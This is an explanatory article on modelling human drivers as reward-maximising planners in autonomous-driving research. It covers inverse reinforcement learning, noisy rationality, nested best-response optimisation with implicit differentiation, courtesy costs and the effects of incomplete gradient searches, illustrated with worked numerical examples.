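# Modelling humans as optimal planners: reward functions, gradient-based choice and their limits

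## The idea of a person as a reward-maximising planner

A self-driving car changing lanes in traffic has to predict what the drivers around it will do. Suppose it has to merge in front of a human driver, and the gap is barely long enough. The merge is easy if the driver brakes, but if the driver holds speed, the self-driving car has to give up or risk a collision. The part of its software that predicts what the person will do is called the human model.

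Many planners have used very simple models of humans. Sadigh's (2017) Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, lists several: the other driver keeps the same velocity, follows one of a set of known trajectories, or acts as a disturbance of limited size. None of these modelled drivers reacts to the self-driving car. A car that plans with such a model never predicts that another driver will make room for it, so it waits.

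*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) models a human driver by giving each possible course of action a score and assuming that the driver takes the one with the highest score. The self-driving car can then compute, before it moves, how the driver would respond to a merge, and can even merge in order to make the driver slow down. Engineers had applied the same underlying idea to people working manual controls in the 1960s, and computer scientists had applied it to taxi drivers' routes in 2008.

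### The merge as a planning problem

The *state* is a description of the road at one instant. In the simulator that Sadigh used, each car contributes four numbers to it: two coordinates, a heading and a speed. An *action* is what a driver does with the controls during one short time step. It consists of two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, with braking as negative acceleration. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns the present state and both drivers' actions into the next state:

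$$x^{t+1} = f(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

Here $x^t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_R^t$ is the self-driving car's action (R for robot) and $u_H^t$ is the human's action. The simulator uses basic physics in which acceleration raises speed, friction lowers it, and the heading changes at a rate equal to speed times steering, so a stationary car cannot turn.

A *reward function* gives each step a number for how good it is to the driver. It is usually a weighted sum of *features*, measurable quantities that a driver plausibly cares about. The designer picks the features, and each is multiplied by a *weight*. Sadigh's driver model has five features: distance to the edges of the road, distance to the middle of the lane, speed compared with the limit, alignment with the road, and nearness to the self-driving car. The nearness feature is a bell-shaped function stretched along the self-driving car's direction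 of travel, so a car ten metres behind the self-driving car counts as closer than one ten metres to its side.

A *planner* adds up the reward over a fixed number of future steps, the *horizon*, and looks for the sequence of actions with the highest total. An *optimal planner* always finds that sequence. The horizon matters in a merge because braking lowers the driver's reward immediately, while the near-collision it prevents is a second or two away. A planner that looks only one step ahead therefore has no reason to brake until very late.

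The table below illustrates the case with invented numbers. The self-driving car merges into either a narrow or a wide gap, and the driver behind either brakes or keeps going. Each entry is a total over the whole horizon.

| Gap | Driver's choice | Lost speed | Braking effort | Closeness | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Brake | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Narrow | Keep speed | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
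| Wide | Brake | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Wide | Keep speed | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A driver modelled as an optimal planner brakes when the self-driving car leaves a narrow gap and keeps their speed when it leaves a wide one. The driver's reward function is the same in both cases, and only the car's move differs. A car that plans with this model can therefore influence people as well as predict them.

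### Rewards on states and rewards on actions

A reward function can depend only on the state at a given moment. For example, the self-driving car in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) receives a large penalty for a collision, a bonus for being in the goal lane, and a small extra reward that shrinks with distance from the centre of the lane.

A snapshot contains no braking effort, though. Without that column in the table, the two options for the wide gap tie at −1, so the planner no longer prefers to keep its speed. A heavier weight on lost speed would break the tie, but it would not fix the underlying defect. One car might travel at 20, 19, 18, 17 and 16 metres per second in successive steps, and another at 20, 17, 19, 16 and 18. Any reward on speed alone gives both the same total because they have the same five speeds, although the second ride would be sickening.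 To distinguish them, the reward function must also depend on the actions.

Driving models tend to use a human reward of the form $r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$, a function of the state and both cars' actions. Including the human's action lets the reward account for effort and comfort. With the other car's action included, the modelled driver can respond differently to a car that is swerving than to one holding steady in the same place.

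This form adds less than it may seem to. Even a driver who cares only about states should take the other car's plan into account, because that plan helps determine which states come next. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* makes this point against models in which the human's action depends only on the present state. Also, the five features on Sadigh's list are all distances, speeds and headings. Her formula allows a penalty for hard braking, but the list does not include one.

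### Noisy rationality

An optimal planner facing the narrow gap brakes every time. Real drivers do not, and a model that gives zero probability to something people sometimes do is of little use for learning from data. The usual repair is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality: the person is more likely to choose an action the higher its reward, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. For the narrow gap,

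$$P(\text{brake}) = \frac{e^{-2}}{e^{-2} + e^{-3}} \approx 0.73$$

and the driver keeps going with probability 0.27. For the wide gap the probability of braking falls to about 0.38.

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both would change nothing. Multiplying both by five would raise the probability of braking for the narrow gap from 73% to more than 99%, although the driver's order of preference would stay the same. The weights in such a model therefore reflect both what the person prefers and how reliably the person acts on it.

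The probability can attach to whole sequences of actions, as in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), or to each single action, scored by the best that can follow it. The paper compares the two using three equally good routes between two places, two of which share their first stretch of road. If the driver chooses among whole routes, each has a probability of one third. If the driver chooses at each junction, the separate route gets one half and the other two get one quarter each, only because of where the roads fork. Sadigh uses the whole-sequence version, with an integral in place of the sum because steering and acceleration vary continuously.

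### Learning the reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* estimates a driver's reward weights from observed behaviour, since the weights can't be measured directly. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains it with a freeway merge, in which a self-driving car could learn the speed and safety preferences of typical drivers from recorded trajectories.

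If the model assumes noisy rationality, the program starts with some weights, computes how the modelled driver would behave, and compares the feature totals with those in the recordings. If the recorded drivers stay further from other cars than the modelled driver does, the program raises the penalty on closeness. It repeats this process until the totals agree. The weights then make the recorded behaviour as probable as the model allows.

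Inferring a person's reward function from their behaviour requires an assumption about how preferences lead to actions. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this the behavioural model. They note that most algorithms use one of three: exact optimality, Boltzmann rationality, or a relative of it called causal entropy maximisation. All three assume that people are optimal apart from some noise. Whether the true reward can be recovered under these assumptions is a mathematical question.

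### From control theory to cars

Control engineers were the first to study the inverse problem, which starts from an optimal policy and looks for the criterion functions that would lead to it. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman gave a much fuller treatment of what became known as the inverse optimal control problem, for linear systems with a single control variable and a quadratic measure of performance.

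A year later, in a NASA report called *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) applied Kalman's method to people. They asked what a human operator must be optimising, if the operator was performing optimally at all. Their performance measure already penalised actions as well as states, with one set of weights on the system's squared errors and another on the squared use of the controls. They could infer only the relative sizes of these weights, so they fixed the weight on control use at one.

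In machine learning, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave three algorithms for solving it. Ng and Russell wanted to teach machines skills by example and to find out what reward a natural system is optimising, but they found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) treated an expert as someone who maximises a weighted sum of known features, and gave driving as an example of a task whose reward is hard to write down. Ziebart and colleagues then made the model probabilistic. Among the distributions over behaviour that match the observed feature totals, they chose the one that adds no further preference, and the exponential rule of noisy rationality follows from that choice.

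In 2016, Sadigh and colleagues applied these ideas to autonomous driving. They describe "approximating the human as an optimal planner", with a reward function learned through inverse reinforcement learning. According to Sadigh's dissertation, the demonstrations came from a single human driver among autonomous cars on precomputed routes, so the system modelled all drivers on one person's habits. The system also assumes that the driver is noisily rational when it learns the reward weights, but that the driver picks the single best response, without noise, when it plans the car's merge.

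### Three claims in one phrase

"People maximise reward" can mean several things, which researchers do not always distinguish. It can mean that people behave *as if* they maximised some reward, so that a computer maximising it would choose roughly the actions people take. It can mean that this reward expresses what people want. It can also mean that people actually decide by comparing the options and picking the best. One of these claims can be true without the others. A driver who always brakes when another car's wheel crosses the lane marking will act like the planner in the table in many narrow merges, without having compared anything. Another driver may weigh the options carefully but act differently from the planner because they misjudge the gap.

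Predicting what people do requires only that they act as if they were planning to maximise a reward. Ziebart and colleagues tested a model based on this assumption, using over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They gave the model the start and destination of 7,403 trips that were not used to train it. The route it rated most likely shared 79% of its distance with the real one, compared with 72% for a model that predicts the fastest route. The predicted and real routes matched over at least 90% of the distance on 53% of the trips, compared with 43% for the fastest-route model. This is a real improvement, but nearly half of the trips still had no close match.

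One of the learned numbers was a penalty of 1.4 seconds for every road segment, whatever its length, which counts against routes made up of many short roads. The penalty only has to help the predicted routes resemble the real ones, so it need not reflect a dislike of road segments among taxi drivers. The model can also match the drivers' reward without identifying their motives, because total reward is a weighted sum of feature totals. If the model's feature totals match the drivers', its total reward does too, whatever the drivers' true weights are.

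The claim that a person acts as if optimising something is nearly empty on its own, because, as Obermayer and Muckler point out, a suitable loss function can make any control system optimal, even an unstable one. They took published mathematical models of people doing tracking tasks and computed the quadratic loss functions those people would have to be minimising. Several of the weights came out negative, which taken literally means that the operator welcomed larger errors. Obermayer and Muckler instead suspected the method. They suggested that the operators might have been responding to a variable the fitted models left out, or optimising something that was not quadratic. Inferring what a person wants requires ruling out explanations like these, and that takes a correct account of how wants lead to actions, including mistakes.

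Neither purpose strictly requires people to optimise in their heads, but how they decide matters when a machine uses the model in situations unlike those in the data. The driver who brakes at a crossing wheel will also brake when the gap is wide, while the planner in the table would carry on. A self-driving car that had observed only narrow merges could not tell the two apart.

Sadigh's modelled driver takes the self-driving car's plan as given and responds to it, rather than trying to outwit the car, because people "do not solve games in everyday tasks". She concedes that this assumption would fail in adversarial situations, but offers it as a hypothesis that is useful enough for ordinary driving. It is still demanding, because it requires the driver to know what the other car will do over the whole planning horizon and to find the best possible response.

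## How an autonomous car plans with the model

The controller that Sadigh and colleagues presented in 2016 makes a new plan at every time step. The self-driving car registers where both vehicles are, searches for the sequence of its own actions that would bring it the most reward over a short horizon, and carries out only the first action before planning again. This is called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control. The horizon is short because that keeps the search manageable and the car's sensors have a limited range. Replanning limits the effect of a wrong prediction, because each new plan starts from what the driver actually did.

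For every plan it considers, the software works out how the driver would respond and scores the plan with that response included.

### Two cars and two reward functions

In the simulator, each driver's controls move only that driver's own car, so the joint dynamics split into two steps:

$$x^{t+1} = f_H\big(f_R(x^t, u_R^t),\, u_H^t\big)$$

$f_R$ moves the self-driving car and $f_H$ moves the human's car. Applying them in either order gives the same result. The designers assume that the car knows the exact position and speed of both vehicles and that nothing random happens to either, which they consider reasonable for short interactions. They treat vehicles that are not closely involved as outside disturbances.

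The self-driving car's total reward for a plan is the sum of its rewards over the $N$ steps of the horizon:

$$R_R(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$$

The bold letters stand for whole sequences of actions, and $x^0$ is the present state. Like the driver's own reward, the basic version of this one favours avoiding collisions and travelling fast. Designers can add other terms, such as one for the car's distance from the left lane. Because the formula also includes the driver's actions and speed, designers can reward the car for what the driver does.

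The driver's reward is a weighted sum of the five features from the previous section, $r_H = w \cdot \phi(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t)$. The features have the following forms.

| Feature | Form |
|---|---|
| Road edge | $c_1 e^{-c_2 d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance to the edge |
| Lane centre | The same shape, with $d$ measured from the middle of the lane |
| Speed | $(v - v_{max})^2$, the squared gap between speed and speed limit |
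| Heading | $\beta_H \cdot n$, largest when the car points straight along the road |
| Other car | A bell-shaped bump around the self-driving car, longer in the direction it is facing |

These forms determine some of the driver's behaviour, whatever the weights. The speed feature treats 5 km/h over the limit the same as 5 km/h under it. The bump around the self-driving car fades quickly with distance. If it had the form $e^{-(d/10)^2}$, with $d$ in metres, it would be 0.37 at ten metres but about 0.0001 at thirty. The modelled driver would therefore hardly react to a car thirty metres away, even one plainly about to cause trouble.

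The designers fit the weights to their single driver with a method that also uses gradients, and the car does not update them while driving.

### Why the designers gave up the full game

The self-driving car's reward depends on what the human driver does, and the driver's reward depends on what the car does, so both have a reason to think strategically. The car might merge to make the driver brake, and the driver might speed up to prevent the merge. The natural description is a two-player game with incomplete information, in which neither player knows the weights in the other's reward function. A solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only their own.

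*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) explains why Dragan and her co-authors did not try to solve this game. The computation is intractable even with a finite list of positions and moves, and the designers knew of no method for continuous steering and acceleration. The game also has many equilibria when the two rewards differ. At a junction, for example, "the car goes and the driver waits" and "the driver goes and the car waits" can both be equilibria, and computing them would not reveal which one the driver has in mind. Even without these difficulties, Dragan argues, the game would poorly describe how people make everyday decisions.

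The support for the claim that people do not compute equilibria comes from outside traffic. The journal version of the work, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), lists in its references Hedden and Zhang's 2002 study of strategic reasoning in matrix games, where a small table gives the players' payoffs. Even if the claim is right, it does not show that people compute something else perfectly.

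The group had tried simpler models of people before. One treated the person as a perfect collaborator who shares the robot's reward, so the robot could plan both sides' actions as if it controlled both. Dragan reports that this is useful as long as the robot replans at every step. Another model kept the shared reward but assumed that people consider only the present step. Someone taking a mug from a robot arm may grab it in the most comfortable way and then have to change grip to put it on a shelf. A robot that expects this can hold out the mug so that the most comfortable grip also works for the shelf.

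Neither model suits traffic, because drivers have their own destinations. The 2016 controller therefore gives the driver a separate reward function. The modelled driver also optimises over the whole horizon, and so plans much further ahead than the person with the mug.

### The driver's best response

The driver in the 2016 controller takes the self-driving car's plan as given and picks the best response to it:

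$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H)$$

"Arg max" means the choice that maximises the quantity after it. The driver does not need to know what the car is optimising, because the car's plan already contains everything relevant to the driver's reward.

In the general version of the model, the driver estimates the car's plan by extrapolating from what the car has done so far, then responds to that estimate. The designers then set the estimate equal to the car's actual plan. They argue that the horizon is short enough for people to extrapolate well.

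The assumption that the human driver knows the car's plan is least convincing just before the car changes what it is doing, which is when it matters most. Suppose the car has been going straight for several seconds and now plans to change lanes. A driver who extrapolates from its past motion would expect it to keep going straight, but the modelled driver already knows about the lane change and starts braking before there is anything to see. A car that plans with this model will therefore expect room to open up earlier than it does. Replanning only partly fixes this, since the next plan starts from the driver's true speed but again assumes that the driver knows the car's plan.

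Economists call this arrangement a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, a later overview of this line of work, also describes the interaction as a leader–follower game. He, Dong and Li (2025) describe models in which a driver who intends to go ahead is the leader and one who intends to yield is the follower. In the 2016 controller, by contrast, the human always follows, an assumption that other researchers have challenged using simulated drivers.

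### One optimisation inside another

The self-driving car now looks for the plan that works out best for itself once the driver has responded:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R)\big)$$

This is a nested optimisation, because the car has to solve the human driver's planning problem each time it evaluates a plan of its own. Control engineers would call the pair of cars an underactuated system, meaning that the controller moves some parts directly and the others only through their connection to those parts. Similarly, a crane operator moves the trolley directly and the hanging load only through the cable.

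The car cannot feasibly try every plan. A plan of ten steps, each with one number for steering and one for acceleration, has twenty numbers. Allowing only three values for each number would give about 3.5 billion plans, and the car would have to solve the driver's problem for each one.

The designers use gradients instead. The *gradient* of the car's reward lists, for each of the twenty numbers, how much the reward would change if that number rose slightly. In gradient ascent, the program starts from some plan, changes it a little in the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and repeats. The 2016 controller uses L-BFGS, a faster *quasi-Newton* method. Such methods estimate how the gradient changes from step to step, which indicates how far away the maximum is, so they need fewer steps. They still only find a plan that is better than similar plans, which may not be the best plan overall.

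When the car changes its plan, its reward changes in two ways: directly, and through the driver's reaction. The chain rule of calculus adds them up:

$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

Two of the three quantities on the right are easy to compute, because the car's reward is an explicit formula in both sets of actions and standard software can differentiate it. The third, $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^* / \partial \mathbf{u}_R$, is the change in the driver's best response for each small change in the car's plan. It is harder to compute because the best response has no formula and must be found by a search. The program could change each of the twenty numbers in the car's plan slightly and repeat the search each time, but that would require twenty extra searches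 for every step of gradient ascent.

### Implicit differentiation

There is a way to get this quantity without any extra searches. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level, so at the driver's best response the gradient of the driver's reward with respect to the driver's own actions is zero:

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R)\big) = 0$$

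If the car changes its plan slightly, the driver moves to a new best response, and the gradient there is zero as well. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero however the car's plan changes, which means that its own derivative with respect to the car's plan must be zero:

$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H \partial \mathbf{u}_R} = 0$$

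Solving for the unknown quantity gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left[\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right]^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\, \partial \mathbf{u}_R}$$

The matrix in brackets is the *Hessian* of the driver's reward, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the reward falls as the driver departs from the best response. The other factor, the cross-derivative, measures how much a change in the car's plan shifts the driver's incentives. The same shift in incentives will barely change the response of a driver whose reward falls sharply, but will greatly change that of a driver who is nearly indifferent between several speeds. If the self-driving car is so far away that the bump around it has faded to nothing, the cross-derivative is close to zero and the car has almost no influence.

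The formula holds only if the driver's reward is smooth and its Hessian has an inverse. The Hessian has no inverse if some action of the driver makes no difference to the reward. The driver's choice must also be unconstrained. If the driver is already braking as hard as the car allows, the gradient of the reward need not be zero, because the driver might brake harder if the car could.

### A worked example

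Suppose that each driver makes a single choice, an acceleration: $h$ for the human and $r$ for the self-driving car. Negative numbers mean braking. The human's reward is

$$R_H = -(h-2)^2 - (h-r)^2$$

so the human would like to accelerate at 2 but also to match the car ahead. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives $-2(h-2) - 2(h-r) = 0$, and the best response is $h = (2+r)/2$. If the car holds its speed, at $r = 0$, the human compromises on $h = 1$.

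The slope of this response is 1/2, so the human brakes half a unit for every unit the car brakes. Implicit differentiation gives the same number without solving for $h$. The second derivative of $R_H$ with respect to $h$ is −4 and the cross-derivative is 2, so the slope is $-(-4)^{-1} \times 2 = 1/2$.

Now let the self-driving car's reward be

$$R_R = -(h+1)^2 - 0.25r^2$$

The car's reward is highest when the human brakes at −1, and it includes a small penalty for any acceleration or braking by the car. At $r = 0$ and $h = 1$, the direct part of the gradient is zero. The part that comes from the car's effect on the human is $-2(h+1) \times 1/2 = -2$. The total is −2, so the reward rises if the car brakes.

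Gradient ascent with steps of half the gradient takes $r$ from 0 to −1, −1.5 and then −1.75, halving the remaining distance to −2 each time. Newton's method, which L-BFGS approximates, also uses the second derivative of the car's total reward. That derivative is −1 here, and the method reaches −2 in one step. The car brakes at −2 and correctly expects the human to respond with $h = 0$.

A car that treats the human as a moving obstacle with a fixed acceleration of 2 does not brake, because in its model braking would lower its own reward without changing what the human does.

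A planner can also predict the human's response correctly and still not use it. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a planner that keeps updating its prediction of the human but sets the slope of the response to zero at each gradient step. In the example, this planner would predict that the human accelerates at 1 when the car holds its speed. It would not brake, because the only part of the gradient it keeps is $-0.5r$, which is zero at $r = 0$.

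| How the car treats the human | Car's choice | Human's response expected | Human's actual response | Car's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration fixed at 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −4 |
| Updated prediction, slope set to zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Best response with its slope | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Dropping the slope makes the problem easier to compute, and *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that it makes the car less aggressive. But in the paper's simulations, this planner on its own was slow to merge in front of a human driver. When it started from behind in the next lane, it overtook but never merged. When it started behind the human in the same lane, it accelerated and then braked to stay where it was. Adding a second layer of planning above it made the first, easier merge quick.

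The example also shows the effect of a limit on braking. Suppose the human cannot or will not go below $h = 0.5$. Once the car brakes harder than −1, the human stops responding, so the car should brake no harder than −1, for a reward of −2.5. A program that kept using a slope of 1/2 would make the car brake at −3, for a reward of −4.5.

### What the car does on the road

This optimisation produced the behaviours that made the controller well known. The designers programmed the aim in several cases, but none of the manoeuvres themselves.

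In a highway scenario, the autonomous car and a human driver start in separate lanes. With the basic reward, the driver carries on undisturbed. The designers then subtract the square of the driver's speed from the car's reward, so its reward is higher when the driver slows down. The car then merges in front of the driver, because the human model predicts that this will make the driver brake.

In another scenario, the car starts ahead of the driver in the same lane, and the designers reward it for the driver's position to the left or to the right. The car places itself across two lanes, leaving the third open for the driver.

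At an intersection where the car's reward is higher if the driver goes first, the car backs up slightly rather than just waiting. The driver's reward function penalises being near the self-driving car, and the penalty reaches furthest in front of the car, into the junction. Reversing moves the penalised area out of the driver's path, so crossing becomes the driver's best response. Dragan notes that the movement works as a signal to the driver, although nothing in the software represents signalling. Che, Okamura and Sadigh (2018) deliberately built signalling into a mobile robot that moves among pedestrians. The robot slows down and stops to show that it will yield, and also sends a message to a device the person wears.

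The car can also influence drivers when it is only trying to reach its own goal. Sadigh and colleagues report that it merges in front of a driver to get there faster. According to *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a car that plans with the model is more efficient than one that treats the driver as a moving obstacle. These results are more relevant to ordinary traffic than those in which the car is rewarded for slowing others down. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* argues that the method works well when designers write the desired human behaviour into the car's reward, but that a reward covering only the car's own goals may make it selfish.

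In simulator studies, real drivers shifted in the directions the car had planned for, though not exactly as far as the model predicted. All of these scenarios involve one human driver, and the designers say they do not know how to set up the problem when several drivers react to the car and to one another.

### Testing what kind of driver it is

A single set of weights fits poorly when drivers differ. Some drivers will never brake for a merging car, whatever the model predicts. In the worked example, if the human ignores the autonomous car and always accelerates at 2, the autonomous car would get a reward of −10 by braking at −2, which is worse than the −9 it would get by doing nothing.

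*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* extends the controller to infer the driver's type. The car keeps a probability for each of a few types, such as attentive and distracted. The distracted type has the same reward function with less weight on avoiding collisions. After each action by the driver, the car raises the probability of the types that make this action more likely, assuming the driver is noisily rational. The car's reward also includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the type.

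The bonus gives the car a reason to provoke a reaction. On an open road, attentive and distracted drivers behave much the same, so watching them reveals little. If the car nudges towards the driver's lane, however, an attentive driver might brake with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the car started with even odds and the driver brakes, the probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82%. In simulation, the car provoked reactions by nudging into lanes, braking lightly in front of the driver and inching forward at intersections. The bonus is added to the ordinary driving reward, which was meant to keep the car avoiding collisions while it tested drivers.

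### Charging the car for inconvenience

In the worked example, the car raises its own reward from −4 to −2 by braking instead of holding its speed. This lowers the human's reward from −2 to −8, a loss that the car's reward does not include.

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, argue that better predictions make this problem worse. Cars that only stayed out of people's way were too timid to be rude, but cars that plan around people's reactions have started to cut them off. Their remedy keeps the best-response model and changes what the car optimises. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and give the car the cost

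$$C_R = C_R^{self} + \lambda_c \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{alt}\}$$

Here $C_R^{self}$ is the car's ordinary cost, $C_H$ is the driver's cost, and $C_H^{alt}$ is what the driver's cost would have been in an alternative situation. The weight $\lambda_c$ sets how much the difference between the driver's two costs counts in the car's total cost. Reducing $C_H$ below $C_H^{alt}$ does not reduce the car's total cost any further.

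Sun and colleagues try three alternatives for judging how much the car inconveniences a human driver: the car is absent, the car does everything it can to help the driver, or the car keeps doing what it was doing. When the driver is going straight through an intersection and the car is turning left across their path, all three give the same result, because the driver would pass undisturbed in each. They differ when the driver wants to turn right in front of the approaching car. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the courteous car slows down and lets the driver go first. If the alternative is a car that keeps going, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so the courteous car drives on without penalty, even if it was already approaching too fast.

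The same contrast appears in the worked example. If the alternative is an absent or helpful car, the human could accelerate at 2 and have a cost of zero. The courteous car then chooses $r = 2(\lambda_c - 1)/(\lambda_c + 1)$. With no weight on courtesy it brakes at −2 as before, at a weight of 1 it holds its speed, and at a weight of 3 it accelerates at 1 to get out of the human's way. If the alternative is a car that holds its speed, the courteous car again stops braking at a weight of 1, but no larger weight makes it accelerate, because courtesy does not reward making the human better off than in the alternative.

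Sun and colleagues considered adding the driver's cost to the car's, but rejected this because the car would be penalized for costs it had not caused, which might make it too cautious. Their formula avoids this problem less often than it seems to, because the alternative cost does not depend on the plan the car is choosing. Subtracting it lowers every plan's total cost by the same amount and leaves the best plan unchanged. The formula can change the car's choice only when some plan would leave the driver better off than in the alternative. If the alternative is a perfectly helpful car, no plan can do this by definition, so the courteous car behaves exactly as if its designers had added the driver's cost.

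*Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* does combine the two rewards directly, with a "selfishness factor" that sets the weight on the car's own reward. Its planner is more considerate than the 2016 controller, but it assumes that the driver optimises the same combination. With equal weights in the worked example, the car would choose an acceleration of about 0.36 and expect the driver to choose 0.45, whereas a driver who cared only about their own reward would choose 1.18.

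The simulations used a road at one-tenth scale and a horizon of one second. When both vehicles were travelling at 0.85 metres per second, the selfish car merged into a small gap and the driver had to brake. As the weight on courtesy rose, the car left larger gaps, until the driver could keep a constant speed. At 0.9 metres per second, the selfish car sped up to cut in, while the courteous car slowed down and merged behind. When turning left, the courteous car waited in the middle of the intersection for the driver to pass.

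In one scenario, the road was blocked and the car had to use the oncoming driver's lane to get past. With a high enough weight on courtesy, the car reversed to block a third vehicle behind it, keeping that vehicle out of the driver's way, and then waited. The courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver. Sun and colleagues concede that this behaviour may not be practical on real roads, and that being courteous to many people at once remains an open problem.

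They solve the car's problem with a shortcut, alternately optimising each side's actions while holding the other's fixed. Taken literally, this leaves out the slope of the driver's response. In the worked example with no weight on courtesy, the method would settle at $r = 0$ and $h = 1$, where each side's choice is best given the other's, and miss the higher reward the car could get by braking. Some of the politeness of a car that plans this way could therefore come from the solver rather than the courtesy term.

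The weight on courtesy is also hard to set. Designers can estimate it from human drivers, and Sun and colleagues report that a courtesy term helps explain recorded lane changes. But they point out that people may want autonomous cars to be more courteous than human drivers, and suggest a higher weight for cars with no passengers.

"Courteous Autonomous Cars" presents the courtesy term as a way to account for human irrationality, because people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. But the irrationality enters only the car's cost. The modelled driver is still an optimal planner who knows the car's plan, and the car uses this model to estimate how much it inconveniences the driver. If a real driver notices the merge later and has to brake harder than the model predicts, the car will underestimate both the inconvenience and the risk.

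## Gradient search and the assumption of local optimality

The 2016 controller uses gradients to compute what an optimal driver would do, and Sadigh and colleagues treat L-BFGS as one of several methods that could do the computation. They do not claim, as a psychologist might, that a driver chooses by starting from a habitual action and adjusting it slightly for as long as each adjustment feels like an improvement. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses a game's equilibrium as a way to compute how drivers resolve a conflict, "not as a claim that drivers solve games".

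However, the car plans with the response the program finds, which may not be the best one. The program may stop too soon or at a *local optimum*, a response that no small change improves, although a quite different one is better. The modelled driver then behaves like someone who chooses by small adjustments, whether or not the designers intended that.

### Stopping the search early

In the worked example from the previous section, the human's reward is $-(h-2)^2 - (h-r)^2$. When the car brakes at $r = -2$, the gradient of this reward is $-4h$ and the best response is $h = 0$. Suppose the program starts its search at $h = 2$ and changes $h$ by 0.1 times the gradient at each step. Each step then covers 40% of the remaining distance.

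| Steps | Predicted acceleration when $r = -2$ | Slope of the prediction in $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.497 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.5 |

A program that stops after three steps predicts that the human is still accelerating, at 0.43. It also predicts a less responsive human, who reduces acceleration by 0.39 units for each unit the car brakes, instead of 0.5. With no steps at all, the human accelerates at 2 whatever the car does, like the moving obstacle in older planners. Cutting the number of steps to save time therefore makes the modelled human more like that obstacle.

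Implicit differentiation does not correct for this, because it assumes that the search has reached a local maximum. In the example, it gives a slope of 0.5 at every point. A car that used this slope after three steps would combine it with a prediction from a search that had not finished, although the slope applies to a finished search.

The step size also affects whether the search succeeds. Steps of 0.25 times the gradient reach zero immediately, but with steps of 0.5 times the gradient the search jumps between 2 and −2 forever. Practical solvers adjust the step size during the search. Khakpour and colleagues use one that accepts a step only if it does not raise the drivers' combined cost, and that stops after at most 50 rounds when they fit the model and 100 when they test it. Some runs reach that limit, and others stall or diverge.

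A partial response might resemble real drivers more closely than the full one. But designers would then have to choose the number of steps to fit people's behaviour rather than the available computing time.

### Ending on the wrong side

More steps do not help a search that is climbing the wrong hill. Suppose a driver has to pass an obstacle, and $y$ is the driver's sideways position, with the obstacle at zero. The driver's reward is

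$$f(y) = -(y^2-1)^2 + 0.2y$$

The first part of the reward makes passing on the left (at −1) and on the right (at 1) equally good, and the second slightly favours the right. The best choice is near 1.02, where the reward is about 0.20. A second peak, near −0.97, has a reward of about −0.20, and the lowest point between the two peaks is at a position of about −0.05.

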